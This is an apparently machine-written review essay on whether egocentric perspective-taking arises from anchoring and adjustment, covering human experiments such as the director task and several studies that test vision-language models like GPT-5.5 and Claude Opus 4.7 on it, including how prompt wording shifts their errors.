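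*Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences* reports another test, which used time pressure. When they had to hurry, liberals and conservatives assumed about the same degree of similarity between themselves and other members of their political group. When they had enough time, liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives did. This is consistent with both groups starting from themselves and liberals then adjusting further.

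The evidence from response times has a serious weakness, which Harris, Clithero and Hutcherson demonstrated in 2018 with choices about food. Decision Neuro Lab's *Applying the DDM* (2019) explains the problem. Suppose a woman is unsure whether she likes lettuce. She might say yes to it for herself and no for someone else only because her answers to the same question vary. People also take longest over foods they are unsure about, so the slow trials will include many of the cases where her two answers differ, even if she chooses for the other person as she does for herself and never adjusts.

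To test whether this was enough to explain the delays, the researchers used a drift diffusion model, which treats a choice as noisy evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. In one version, the chooser began with her own preferences and later shifted to the other person's. In the simpler version, she used the other person's preferences from the start. Participants did take longer over "different" choices, but the simpler version generally fit most participants' data better, after a penalty for the extra complexity of the version with a shift. Brain recordings were also consistent with the simpler version, since signals of a food's value appeared at about the same time whether people chose for themselves or for someone else.

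Similar reasoning could explain the 193-millisecond delay in the sarcasm experiment. Messages that are hard to classify will get slower answers and more answers that go against the participant's own reading. This reasoning can't so easily explain why the deadline made answers more egocentric, because being unsure should make people less consistent, not more reliant on what they know. An *Appendix* to the food study also argues that psychologists often describe anchoring and adjustment too loosely for anyone to know how to model it computationally. Defenders of the theory can therefore choose when the adjustment begins, how sudden it is and who makes it.

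Researchers also dispute how anchoring works in general. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports in its subtitle "No Evidence for Unidirectional Adjustment From Anchors", meaning movement in one direction away from the starting value. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an earlier finding that tired participants adjust less, but found no larger anchoring bias in people who had just woken up in the middle of the night. Neither paper studies perspective-taking, but both weaken the case for assuming that a bias toward a starting point must come from effortful adjustment that stops too soon.

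### Four rival explanations

If adjustment is serial, listeners consider the speaker's perspective only after their own, so it should not affect their earliest eye movements. Several studies have found that it does. *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution* (Nadig and Sedivy, 2002) reports that five- and six-year-olds were sensitive to their partner's perspective when they spoke and to common ground as they listened. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) groups this study with Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) and others that found an influence of the speaker's perspective from the earliest moments. On this alternative account, common ground is one of several cues that listeners use as soon as they hear the words, and they make errors when another cue, such as a very good match between the words and an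 object hidden from the speaker, outweighs it.

Using common ground can take effort even when people do it early. In *Using perspective to resolve reference* (Cane et al., 2016), listeners used the speaker's perspective before they heard the noun, but only if they were holding little else in memory. Under a heavy memory load, listeners who tried to use the speaker's perspective did worse at the memory task. Cane et al. conclude that people need both motivation and spare capacity to use another person's perspective. If a distracting second task makes people worse at perspective-taking, that shows perspective-taking requires effort, but not that the effort comes after an egocentric first guess. This limit applies to the experiment by Lin, Keysar and Epley in the previous section.

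Dale Barr, one of Keysar's co-authors on the candle experiment, suggested in 2003 that people's own knowledge contaminates their interpretation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Self-Anchoring* describes this proposal as "Different process, same outcome". In serial adjustment, people start from their own view because it's a reasonable first guess, whereas in contamination, what they know influences their interpretation whether they want it to or not, and they then correct for it too weakly.

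Some of the best evidence for contamination comes from the original director task, where listeners favoured the shared objects until the director spoke, then looked at the candle hidden from the director. They had taken the director's view into account before there was anything to interpret, and the director's words then seem to have disrupted this, so it's hard to describe the listeners as starting from their own view.

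Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed in 2016 that people consider both perspectives at the same time and give each a weight. For the hidden candle, the formula is:

P(hidden) = *w* × P(hidden | own view) + (1 − *w*) × P(hidden | common ground)

Here *w* is the weight on one's own view. The first P is the overall probability of choosing the hidden candle, and the others are the probabilities of choosing it from each perspective alone. A listener with *w* = 1 would be completely egocentric, and one with *w* = 0 would consider only common ground.

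Ryskin and colleagues used the same idea to estimate weights from the conversations of 76 pairs of people, who took turns telling each other which object to click on. When a speaker could see only one banana, she included its size ("the big banana") 8% of the time. When both partners could see two bananas of different sizes, the figure was 98%. The interesting case is when only the speaker could see the second banana, so that "big" was no help to the listener. Speakers still included the size 66% of the time. Putting these figures into the formula gives

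0.66 = *w* × 0.98 + (1 − *w*) × 0.08

and so *w* = 0.58/0.90 = 0.64. When the same people were listening, their eye movements fitted a weight of about 0.27, so they seem to have been more egocentric as speakers than as listeners.

The weight on one's own view also fell with practice, from 0.73 in the first half of the session to 0.57 in the second for speakers, and from 0.43 to 0.20 for listeners. The comparison between speaking and listening is rough, because the listening weights rest on the assumption that the share of looks at an object equals the probability of choosing it. For 18 of the 152 speakers, the formula gave an impossible weight, below 0 or above 1, which Ryskin and colleagues attribute to noise.

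A weight between 0 and 1 on each perspective explains why researchers find early traces of both. But Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, think that giving both perspectives weight at the same time seems incompatible with some of the findings. The disruption described in the title may be one difficulty, because averaging two perspectives gives no obvious reason for a conflict between them to disrupt inference.

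Hawkins and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that the formula doesn't explain why *w* has the value it does. Their answer is that people choose how much effort to put into the other person's perspective by comparing the benefit with the cost:

value = expected accuracy − β × (weight on the partner's view)

β is the penalty on effort. If it is zero, the best choice is to rely entirely on the partner's view. In a simulation with β = 0.1, the best weight on the partner's view was 0.33 for a speaker and 0.55 for a listener, so both did best by being partly egocentric. The benefit of considering the partner's view also depends on the partner. A listener who expects the speaker to choose her words carefully can think less about what she sees.

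Speakers do seem to be careful in this way. In an online game with 83 pairs, Hawkins and colleagues covered some cells of a grid so that only the listener could see what was in them. Speakers then used 1.25 more words on average to describe their target, even though nothing they could see made the extra words necessary. A visible object of the same shape as the target added only 0.56 words.

Another 116 pairs took part in a repeat of a director task by Keysar, Lin and Barr, run in two versions. Listeners tried to move the hidden object on 51% of critical trials when directors had to use the original script, compared with 20% when directors chose their own words. Independent judges found that the scripted phrases described the hidden object at least as well as they described the target, while the directors' own phrases described the target much better. Listeners made fewer errors when a phrase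 distinguished the two objects better (a correlation of −0.81). This strongly supports the suspicion that scripts inflate the error rate, although listeners still made some errors when directors chose their own words.

The evidence that listeners adjust their effort to their partner is weaker. Errors fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to listeners learning how little effort their partner was making. But after every mistake, the program put the object back, notified both players and prompted them to try again. Listeners could have improved just by learning from this feedback that hidden objects were never the answer.

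Hawkins and colleagues see their account as explaining where the weights in a weighting model come from, not as competing with weighting. They leave open which mental processes make perspective-taking effortful. One could even combine their account with serial adjustment by supposing that people decide how many steps are worth taking.

### Why the same error rate fits every account

Suppose a listener takes the hidden candle on 30% of trials. The hidden candle is the smallest he can see, so it best fits "the small candle" from his own view, and P(hidden | own view) = 1. It isn't in common ground, so P(hidden | common ground) = 0. With *w* = 0.3, the weighting formula gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

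Serial adjustment gives the same figure if he starts with the hidden candle on every trial and fails to correct himself on 30% of them. Contamination also gives it if he initially mistakes the hidden candle for the one meant on 60% of trials and notices half the time. A listener who weighs effort against accuracy might find that *w* = 0.3 is the best trade-off. The formula can also be read in two ways, since he might give his own view 30% of the weight and common ground 70% on every trial, or use only his own view on 30% of trials and only common ground on the rest. More trials under the same conditions would not rule out any of these possibilities.

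Changing the time limit helps test for serial adjustment. If a participant who adjusts serially is equally likely to complete the correction at any moment, at a rate that leaves 30% of trials uncorrected after two seconds, the predictions are as follows.

| Time allowed | Serial adjustment | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 74% | 30% |
| 1 second | 55% | 30% |
| 2 seconds | 30% | 30% |
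| 4 seconds | 9% | 30% |

The results of the sarcasm experiment resemble the middle column and rule out fixed weights, at least for that task. But nobody who thinks effort matters believes the weights are fixed. People who know they'll have to hurry may decide in advance to rely more on their own view, which would raise *w* without any adjustment during the trial. Participants in both of Epley and colleagues' time-pressure experiments knew about the three-second limit beforehand.

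A surprise deadline would be more informative, because a listener who can't predict when he'll have to answer can't prepare by choosing a different weight. If he starts from his own view and adjusts step by step, early signals should still produce more egocentric answers than late ones. If he set his weights before the trial, early answers might be more random, but they shouldn't lean further toward the hidden candle.

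Researchers can also look at the 70% of trials in which the listener chooses correctly. Under serial adjustment, he starts from the hidden candle on these trials too, so his eyes or hand should lean toward it early on nearly all of them. If he uses one perspective or the other on each trial, there should be no early lean. If he blends the two perspectives, he would lean partly toward the hidden candle from the start, without switching from one candle to the other. Averages across trials hide these differences, because a small lean on every trial and a large one on a few can produce the same curve.

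Most of the accounts allow a second task to increase errors, so distraction can distinguish between them only if researchers control when it happens. If people interpret the director's words egocentrically and then correct themselves, a distraction that begins just after he has spoken should cause the most errors. If they take his perspective into account beforehand, a distraction before he speaks should cause more. The results of Cane et al. favour some preparation of this kind, since the memory load removed an effect that otherwise appeared before the noun.

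Incentives do little to separate the explanations, because money should reduce the bias whether it leads people to take more steps of adjustment, makes a lower *w* worthwhile, or makes people correct harder for contamination, if they can. The extra time that paid participants take would be more informative. If people adjust serially, they should slow down mainly when the two views differ, and the slowest answers should be the least egocentric. To test for a division of effort, one could leave the money out and tell some listeners in advance that the director is reading from a careless script. If effort is divided, these listeners should make fewer errors from the first trial, before any feedback. Serial adjustment gives no reason to expect this unless people also adjust more for careless partners.

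Serial adjustment is currently more convincing as an explanation of deliberate estimates than of how people understand speech. Participants given Tom's stories had seconds to think about a listener's interpretation, and a deadline shifted their answers in the direction the theory predicts. When people follow spoken instructions, common ground can influence them before they've heard the whole phrase, so a purely egocentric first stage looks unlikely. The two kinds of task may well involve different processes, and combining eye-movement evidence from one with time-pressure evidence from the other doesn't establish a single process for both.

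A tester can limit how much a model writes before answering, instead of limiting its time. If the model starts from its own perspective and adjusts, the tests should show the following signs.

- Its estimates should follow its own information in both directions. The tester changes what the model knows and keeps what the other person knows the same, as in Tom's stories. A weighted average would also pass this test, so passing it is only a start.
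- The bias should shrink as the model does more reasoning. When the tester cuts the reasoning short and demands an answer, the answers should become more egocentric and not just more random.
- On problems that the model eventually gets right, answers that the tester demands partway through should often be the egocentric one, and seldom any other wrong answer.
- When asked for a single estimate, it should give a value near the end of its plausible range that is closest to its own view. The tester should ask for the range in a separate conversation.
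- An instruction to accept the first reasonable answer should raise estimates that start too high and lower estimates that start too low. If it moves both in the same direction, the instruction has changed something else.
- The pattern should be stronger with a second viewpoint than in a version with the same right answers and a rule in place of the person. Otherwise the model may simply have trouble ignoring part of its prompt.

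## Giving the director task to vision-language models

To give the director task to a model, a tester replaces the shelf with a picture or a text description, types out the director's request, and asks the model to name one object or its position. The tester usually sees only the final choice, so a model that starts on the wrong object and corrects itself is scored as correct. A model's errors are therefore more like the moves that Keysar and colleagues counted than the reaches.

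Without eye movements, a model's one-word answer can't show whether a difference lies in how often it takes the director's view or in how it does so. When Symeonidou and colleagues looked at people's gaze separately for correct and incorrect trials, they found no significant difference between children, adolescents and adults in how they took the director's view. Tamnes, Overbye and colleagues (2018), in *Social Perspective Taking Is Associated With Self-Reported Prosocial Behavior*, suggest that age may therefore change how often people take his view rather than how they do it.

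Models also have no deadline. The nearest equivalent is a limit on how much they may write before answering, and testers have set very different limits. The prompt also has to supply everything that people learn from the procedure, for example by swapping roles for a practice round or seeing the shelf from the director's side. If the prompt doesn't state which objects the director could be talking about, a model has to guess.

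### Grids in pictures and in text

Prunty and colleagues stayed fairly close to the original task. Their models saw a four-by-four grid of objects, with opaque backs on some cells, and a request from a "user" standing on the other side. They answered by naming a cell, such as C2. The paper prints two versions of the instructions. In one, the user wants an item "that they can see", and in the other, the user has never seen the grid and doesn't know where anything is. Both versions make it hard to argue that the user might mean a hidden object, which is one of Rubio-Fernández's objections to the human task.

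A program generated 8,000 grids, each as a picture and as text. In some trials a hidden object competed with the target. In others no hidden object fitted the request, and these served as controls, like the trials with the toy monkey in the candle experiment. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and o3. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. All four could call a "think" tool before submitting an answer, so the other two could also write out their reasoning.

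In the main result, o3's accuracy on requests that used a position from the director's point of view, such as "topmost" or "leftmost", fell from 0.97 without a hidden competitor to 0.37 with one. That figure combines easier and harder requests, which the following table separates. The 25% is calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| Request to o3 | No hidden competitor | Hidden competitor |
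|---|---|---|
| Description only ("red book") | 96% | 72% |
| Size ("largest") | 99% | 54% |
| Height ("topmost") | 97% | 51% |
| Side, from the director's view ("leftmost") | 97% | about 25% |

The size requests are the most similar to "the small candle", and on these o3's accuracy fell from almost perfect to little better than half. It did better with plain descriptions, presumably because the hidden object then fits the words no better than the target does. Requests with "leftmost" or "rightmost" add a Level-2 problem, since the director's left is the model's right. o3 could handle that reversal alone, but did much worse when it also had to rule out a hidden object.

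An accuracy of 0.37 doesn't mean that 63% of answers were egocentric errors, as an example from the paper shows. The director asks for "the rightmost blue, non-striped item of clothing from my point of view", and the correct item is in C3. A model that doesn't swap left and right will pick D1 or D4. A model that swaps them correctly but ignores the opaque backs will pick A1, which the director can't see, so it has used half of the director's perspective. Prunty and colleagues plot where the wrong answers fell but don't report how often each model made each mistake. On left-right requests from the director's side, o3's errors were closer to the correct cell, whereas the other three models often chose items far to the wrong side.

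The other models' scores on the same mix of position requests are harder to interpret. GPT-4o fell from 0.45 to 0.13 and o4-mini from 0.66 to 0.17. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 0.10 to 0.08, but this doesn't mean it was good at ignoring hidden objects, because it could hardly do these trials at all. It failed mostly because it almost never swapped left and right.

The text version tests whether poor vision explains the models' errors. Each cell of the text grid lists the object's name, relevant properties and numerical size, and carries the label "[BLOCKED]" if the director can't see into it. With this grid, a model can't mistake a small star for a large one or overlook a grey panel.

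The models did better with text. Excluding the left-right requests, they averaged 95% accuracy in text and 74% in pictures when there was no hidden competitor. A hidden competitor lowered these averages to 42% and 29%. The coefficients for o3 imply a fall from over 99% to about 64% in text, and from 93% to 54% in pictures. Poor vision therefore makes the task harder but can't be the main reason for the fall.

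The text version doesn't show whether the difficulty has anything to do with the director. A model might do just as badly if the prompt mentioned no other person and told it to ignore every cell marked "[BLOCKED]". Dumontheil and colleagues made this comparison with people, but Prunty and colleagues didn't include it.

### Nine models and twelve scenes

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler scene and a wider range of models. Their pictures show three blocks of different sizes on a table, each with a letter and a colour. A director figure stands on the far side, and a partition hides one block from it. In one scene the hidden block is the largest, so when the director says "move the largest block to the right", it means the medium block. Across the twelve scenes, the researchers varied the colours, the letters, the target's position and whether the director asked for the largest or smallest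 block, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing a particular colour or place.

Each model received three separate prompts for every scene:

- The visibility prompt asked which blocks the director could see.
- The move prompt gave the director's request and asked which block to move.
- The two-step prompt asked the visibility question again and then asked for the move.

The models answered in colour words, without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers repeated every prompt three times and counted the majority result, so each score is out of 12.

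| Model | Visibility | Move | Egocentric moves | Visibility, two-step | Move, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
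| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

The models were right 71.3% of the time about what the director could see, but chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time, an explicit-applied gap of 59.3 percentage points. In 77.8% of cases they chose the hidden block.

The 12.0% average comes almost entirely from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which made 12 of the 13 correct moves. Claude Opus 4.7 made the other, and the remaining seven models made none. A model guessing at random among three blocks would get about three of the 12 scenes right under the majority rule, so these seven were clearly not guessing, and something drew them to the hidden block.

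That something could be their own view of the table or the wording, as with Guo and colleagues' basic prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the request is ambiguous to anyone who considers all the blocks.

### What the controls rule out

Errors on the task can be blamed on perspective-taking only if the models can find the largest block and follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested these abilities with two controls. One removed the partition, so that the director could see everything. The other moved the director to the model's side of the table, where the partition no longer blocked the director's view. In both controls, the right answer became the largest or smallest block in the picture.

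All seven models passed both controls, scoring 12 out of 12 in each, except Grok 4.3, which scored 11 when the director was on the model's side. The scores are based on the block's letter and ignore its colour. Models tended to call a blue block cyan, and each would have lost two scenes under strict scoring. The researchers left out Qwen 3.5 Plus and Kimi K2.6 because they were slow to respond.

So the models could compare sizes and carry out the request. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the original failures to perspective-taking, but the controls support this less well. In both controls, the right answer is the block that an egocentric model would choose, so a program that ignored the director and always picked the largest block when asked for the largest would score 12 out of 12 on each. We can't tell from the controls whether a model considered the director's view and failed to use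 it, never considered it, or thought the request was about the whole table. A control that kept the right answer the same but replaced the director with a rule would be more informative, as it is with people.

In the same-side control, where the director was on the model's side of the table, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly listed what the director could see in only seven scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. Zhang and colleagues think the two Claude models may still have treated the partition as blocking the director's view. If so, some correct answers to the visibility prompt in the main test may have come from assuming that anything behind the partition was hidden, rather than from working out the director's line of sight. The 71.3% would then overstate how well the models understood what the director could see.

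The researchers also tried four blocks, again in 12 scenes, to test whether having more to track made the models worse. On the move prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro still got all 12 right, five of the other six models still got none, and Grok 4.3 went up from none to three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model either uses the director's view when acting or doesn't, and that limited working memory doesn't explain the failure.

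This seems too strong. Models that already score zero can't do worse, and four blocks may have been as easy as three for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The two-step prompt is more informative because more of its scores had room to fall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from ten correct moves to five, GPT-5.5 from ten to nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 from two to one. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 12. At least one model seems to use the director's view less reliably when more objects are on the table.

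### Asking about visibility first

The two-step prompt raised correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct moves, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10. Evidently these models could work out the right move from the picture, but didn't when the prompt asked only for the move.

Zhang and colleagues describe this improvement as recovery through chain-of-thought, meaning that the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and they write in their abstract that reasoning "rescues several models". The two-step prompt does let a model reason before answering, but it also chooses the first step, which hints that what the director can see is relevant. A model left to reason freely might never consider this. An experiment could separate the effect of reasoning from that of the hint by letting the models write at any length before answering the plain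 move prompt, with no mention of visibility.

The individual results don't fit a simple account in which a model works out the director's view and then acts on it. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to knowing the director's view without using it, since with the two-step prompt it listed the visible blocks correctly in eight scenes but made the right move in only two. GPT-5.4 made no correct moves, but with that prompt it also answered the visibility question correctly in only three scenes, compared with ten when that was the only question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made ten correct moves but gave only seven correct lists, so in at least three scenes it moved the right block after listing the visible blocks incorrectly.

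Asking first doesn't always help. In Guo and colleagues' version of the task, asking first made most of the models they tested choose the hidden block more often.

### Are the models like children?

Zhang and colleagues use the explicit-applied gap to compare the nine models with people. The models' average gap is 0.59, which is larger than the 0.44 the researchers calculate for adults and the same as their figure for adolescents aged 14 to 17. They describe the models' errors as more like those of children than of adults, but don't assign any model a developmental age.

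The worst of the comparison's several problems is that a model can reduce its gap by doing worse on the visibility prompt. Kimi K2.6 correctly reported what the director saw in five of 12 scenes and never made the right move, so its gap is 0.42. That is almost exactly the adult figure, and the closest to it of the nine models. Gemini 3.0 Pro got everything right, so its gap is zero. Of the adult groups, it is closest to autistic adults, whose gap is 0.34. Zhang and colleagues themselves call this result an artefact.

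The visibility half of the gap also comes from a much easier test for people than for the models. Dumontheil and colleagues gave people a single check before the task, and everyone passed. The models had to list every visible block in 12 scenes, and did so correctly 71.3% of the time. If they had all taken and passed the human check, their average gap would be 0.88, well above the 0.72 of the youngest children, who were seven to nine. On correct moves alone, the models look worse than any human age group, with 12% against about 28% for those children.

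The human figures also depend on the version of the task. Tamnes and colleagues tested 293 people aged 7 to 26 on a version in which they clicked on the object to put it in a basket, instead of dragging it in a particular direction. They made far fewer errors than the participants of Dumontheil and colleagues. The difference between following the director and following a rule was also smaller, with a partial eta squared of 0.17 on the critical trials, compared with 0.77 in the earlier study. Adolescents still made more errors than adults with the director (p = 0.007) but not with the rule, which is stronger evidence for a late improvement in perspective-taking than the earlier study provided. But a model with a gap of 0.44 would no longer look like an adult when compared with these participants.

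Accuracy among the participants of Dumontheil and colleagues was spread across the scale, while eight of the nine models got either all or none of the moves right. Tamnes and colleagues excluded seven of their 302 recruits for getting none of the critical director trials right, which they took as a sign that someone hadn't understood the task or wasn't trying. The same rule would exclude seven of the nine models. Scores of zero were more common in the harder version that Dumontheil and colleagues used, but even there most people got at least one move right.

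The scoring explains some of this difference. Because only the majority result counts, a model that made the right move in one of three attempts at every scene would score zero out of 12, the same as a model that never made it. Twelve scenes are also too few to show that a model never succeeds. If each scene is an independent trial, a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Reporting all 36 attempts would show whether the models are all-or-none.

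Finally, the models had to name one of the colours, so they couldn't ask "which one do you mean?" or point out that the director might not know about the largest block. They also got only scripted requests, which made people err more often in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues. However, the models had no deadline and no harmless instructions between the critical ones, which may have made the task easier for them.

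These results make "childlike" a poor description of the models. Children reach for the wrong object only some of the time, and less often as they get older. Most of these models chose the hidden block nearly every time, but several stopped doing so when the prompt included one more question.

### Newer models

Prunty and colleagues published in March 2026 but used versions of the OpenAI models dated between July 2024 and April 2025. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper came out in August 2026, used more recent models, though the newer ones among them didn't always do better. On the plain prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash got none of the moves right and Gemini 3.0 Pro got all of them.

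Guo and colleagues have since tested ten models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, on 160 scenes with numbered blocks. They asked each model for 800 replies to each prompt. All the models reasoned at a medium setting before answering. When the prompt asked only for the move, five of the six GPT models that received it chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, which is the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-6 models, did so more often. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with open weights, chose the hidden block in about 25% of replies.

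GPT-5.5 is the most useful case because both studies tested it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it chose the hidden block in 10 of 12 scenes and never made the right move. In Guo and colleagues' test, it chose the hidden block in no more than 7% of replies. Reasoning may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues had switched it off for the plain move prompt. But the tests also used different pictures, labels and prompt wording, and nobody has run GPT-5.5 on the same scenes with only the reasoning changed. Because the results differ so much between the tests, the model's score in the first can't be a fixed property of the model.

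A model can also avoid the hidden block and still pick the wrong one of the blocks the director sees, so a low rate of hidden-block choices doesn't guarantee success. Guo and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, so their results don't show whether newer Claude models have improved, or whether Gemini 3.0 Pro's perfect score would hold with different scenes and wording.

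## Checking whether the test's own questions cause the error

To find out whether a model that moves the hidden block had worked out what the director can see, many tests ask in one prompt what the other person can see and what the model will do. Guo and colleagues found that, for most of the models they compared, asking the first question changed what the model did. This matters because testers usually conclude that a model that gets the first question right and the second wrong knows the other person's view but doesn't use it. That conclusion assumes the model would have done the same thing without the first question.

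### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

In their main set of pictures, the partition hides the largest of three or four numbered cubes from the director. Each cube's edge is at least 1.2 times as long as that of the next one down, and the numbers are random. The prompt tells the model that it can see every block itself. Question A then asks, "Which numbered blocks can the director see?" Question B has two main versions:

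- In the meaning version, the director says "the largest block" and the prompt asks, "Which number does the director mean?"
- In the move version, the director says "move the largest block" and the prompt asks, "Which number will you move?"

The right answer to both is the largest block that the director can see.

When Guo and colleagues compared two prompts, they changed one part and kept the rest identical to the byte. They sent each prompt five times with all 160 scenes, mixing the calls for both prompts in random order. The mixing matters because results vary between batches of calls. Given the same prompt, GPT-6 Sol chose the hidden block in 48% of its replies in one batch and 56% in another.

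The table gives the share of replies to the move version that chose the hidden block.

| Model | Without the visibility question | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | +11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | +11.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | +46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | +88.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | +77.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | +41.0 |
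| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | +16.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | −0.6 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | −0.4 |

Asking the models what the director could see made them choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 points for the six GPT models and by 17 points for Qwen. Guo and colleagues detected no change for Grok 4.6 or for Muse Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable GPT model in the study, received only the prompt with the visibility question. It chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies, so the question can't have raised its rate much.

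The most striking case is GPT-5.6 Terra. When the prompt included both questions, it listed the visible blocks correctly and then chose the hidden one in 83% of its replies. Without the visibility question, it chose the right block 91% of the time. A tester who used only the two-question prompt would report a severe failure to use the director's view.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Asking any question first might have caused the models' errors. When Guo and colleagues replaced the visibility question with "How many blocks are on the table?", hidden-block choices changed by at most 5.4 points on five GPT models and fell by 15.3 points on Qwen.

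Three GPT models received both versions with and without the visibility question. Adding the question raised their hidden-block choices by 49 to 88 points in the move version, but by at most 3.6 points in the meaning version. If the question had only drawn attention to the hidden block, it should have caused as many errors in the meaning version as in the move version. The models were also about equally accurate in both versions about what the director could see, so they hadn't lost track of the director's view when the second question was about moving.

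Information about the director's view doesn't explain much of the rise either. In another control, the prompt stated which blocks the director could see. On the four models tested both ways, asking the question raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 87 points more than giving this statement did. The statement raised them only on GPT-6 Sol, by 21 points. But the models didn't have to write a report in this control, so it can't separate the effect of reading the question from the effect of writing an answer.

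Moving the visibility question didn't remove its effect on GPT models. When it came after the move question, hidden-block choices still rose by 19 to 63 points on three of them. A model reads the whole prompt, and in this study also reasons, before it writes either answer, so a later question can still affect the move. When the visibility question came alone in an earlier turn, the rise was 28 to 95 points. Qwen's hidden-block choices rose when the question came afterwards but fell when it came in an earlier turn.

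The models also weren't just picking the block with the largest number. In the 120 of 160 scenes where that block wasn't the hidden one, the rise on the GPT models was about as large, at 12 to 87 points.

### How asking changes the next question

Guo and colleagues think the visibility question changes how a model interprets the question that comes with it. They compare this with a finding by Schwarz, Strack and Mai about surveys. When a survey introduces a question about people's relationships together with a following one about their lives as a whole, people tend to answer the second as if it excluded the relationship, because they have just covered that. Similarly, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. The meaning version asks about the director again, so it creates no such contrast,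 and the visibility question has hardly any effect on it.

If this is right, slightly rewording the move question should change how often models choose the hidden block, and it does. When the question was "Which number does the director want you to move?", hidden-block choices fell by 12 to 76 points on the six GPT models. When it was "Which number is on the block that you will move?", which emphasizes the model's own action, hidden-block choices rose by 4 to 31 points on four of the six.

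After the first rewording, the question named what the director wanted, but GPT-5.6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 44% of replies and GPT-6 Luna in 63%. The contrast between the director's view and the model's own move therefore can't fully explain these two models' errors.

### What the reasoning traces add

Qwen and Muse Glimmer return their reasoning traces, which give a more direct look at how the two models interpreted the request. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra sort 4,800 traces by the rule behind the final choice. Two people who didn't know the hypotheses also sorted a sample of 36. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on all 36 and the other on 34.

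In the move version, Qwen picked the largest block in its own view in 12% of traces without the visibility question and 39% with it. In the meaning version, it did so in one trace out of 800. In the first such trace, Qwen concluded that the director's phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks".

When Qwen chose a hidden block, it had usually written that the director couldn't see that block. The next table sorts its hidden-block choices in the move version by what it had written about the director.

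| What Qwen had written about the chosen block | Without the visibility question | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The director can see it | 114 | 16 |
| The director can't see it | 2 | 318 |
| Neither | 83 | 0 |
| All hidden-block choices | 199 | 334 |

Asking the question seems to have replaced one mistake with another. Without the question, when Qwen chose the hidden block, it was most often because it treated the block as visible to the director. Asking nearly eliminated this mistake, but in 318 of 334 cases Qwen now chose the block while its output described it as hidden from the director. The net rise of 17 points therefore understates the question's effect.

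These traces end with Qwen's own view, which is where anchoring and adjustment would start. With the visibility question, Qwen worked out the director's view in all 800 traces, but in these 318 it then set that view aside. The coding is based on the last rule Qwen applied and doesn't record which block it considered first. If someone adjusts step by step, further work on the other person's view should also make them less egocentric, but here it came with more choices of the hidden block. A model can evidently give the egocentric answer for a reason other than insufficient adjustment.

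This evidence is weaker if the written reasoning had little to do with the choice. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. On easy maths problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT bypassed the altered step without mentioning it in 94.5% of cases and still got the right answer. On hard reasoning problems, it followed the error to a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases. A written step may therefore have little effect on the answer when the task is easy for the model, and choosing among three or four blocks could well be easy for Qwen. Their method also tests only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it describes how the model reached it.

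The rewordings point to the same explanation without relying on traces. But the two kinds of evidence come from different models, because the GPT models returned no traces and Guo and colleagues didn't try the rewordings on Qwen.

Muse Glimmer chose a hidden block 163 times with the visibility question, and in 160 of those choices its reasoning described the block as visible to the director. Unlike Qwen, it was apparently misjudging lines of sight, but a count of hidden-block choices alone would not separate the two kinds of error.

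### An ambiguous request or a real failure?

Rubio-Fernández's objection to the human task can also be used to defend the models. The basic prompt doesn't rule out the hidden block, since the director might know about it from watching someone set the table. Prunty and colleagues assume that a director who can't see an object wouldn't refer to it. That is a sensible guess in most conversations, but a model that guesses otherwise hasn't necessarily ignored the director.

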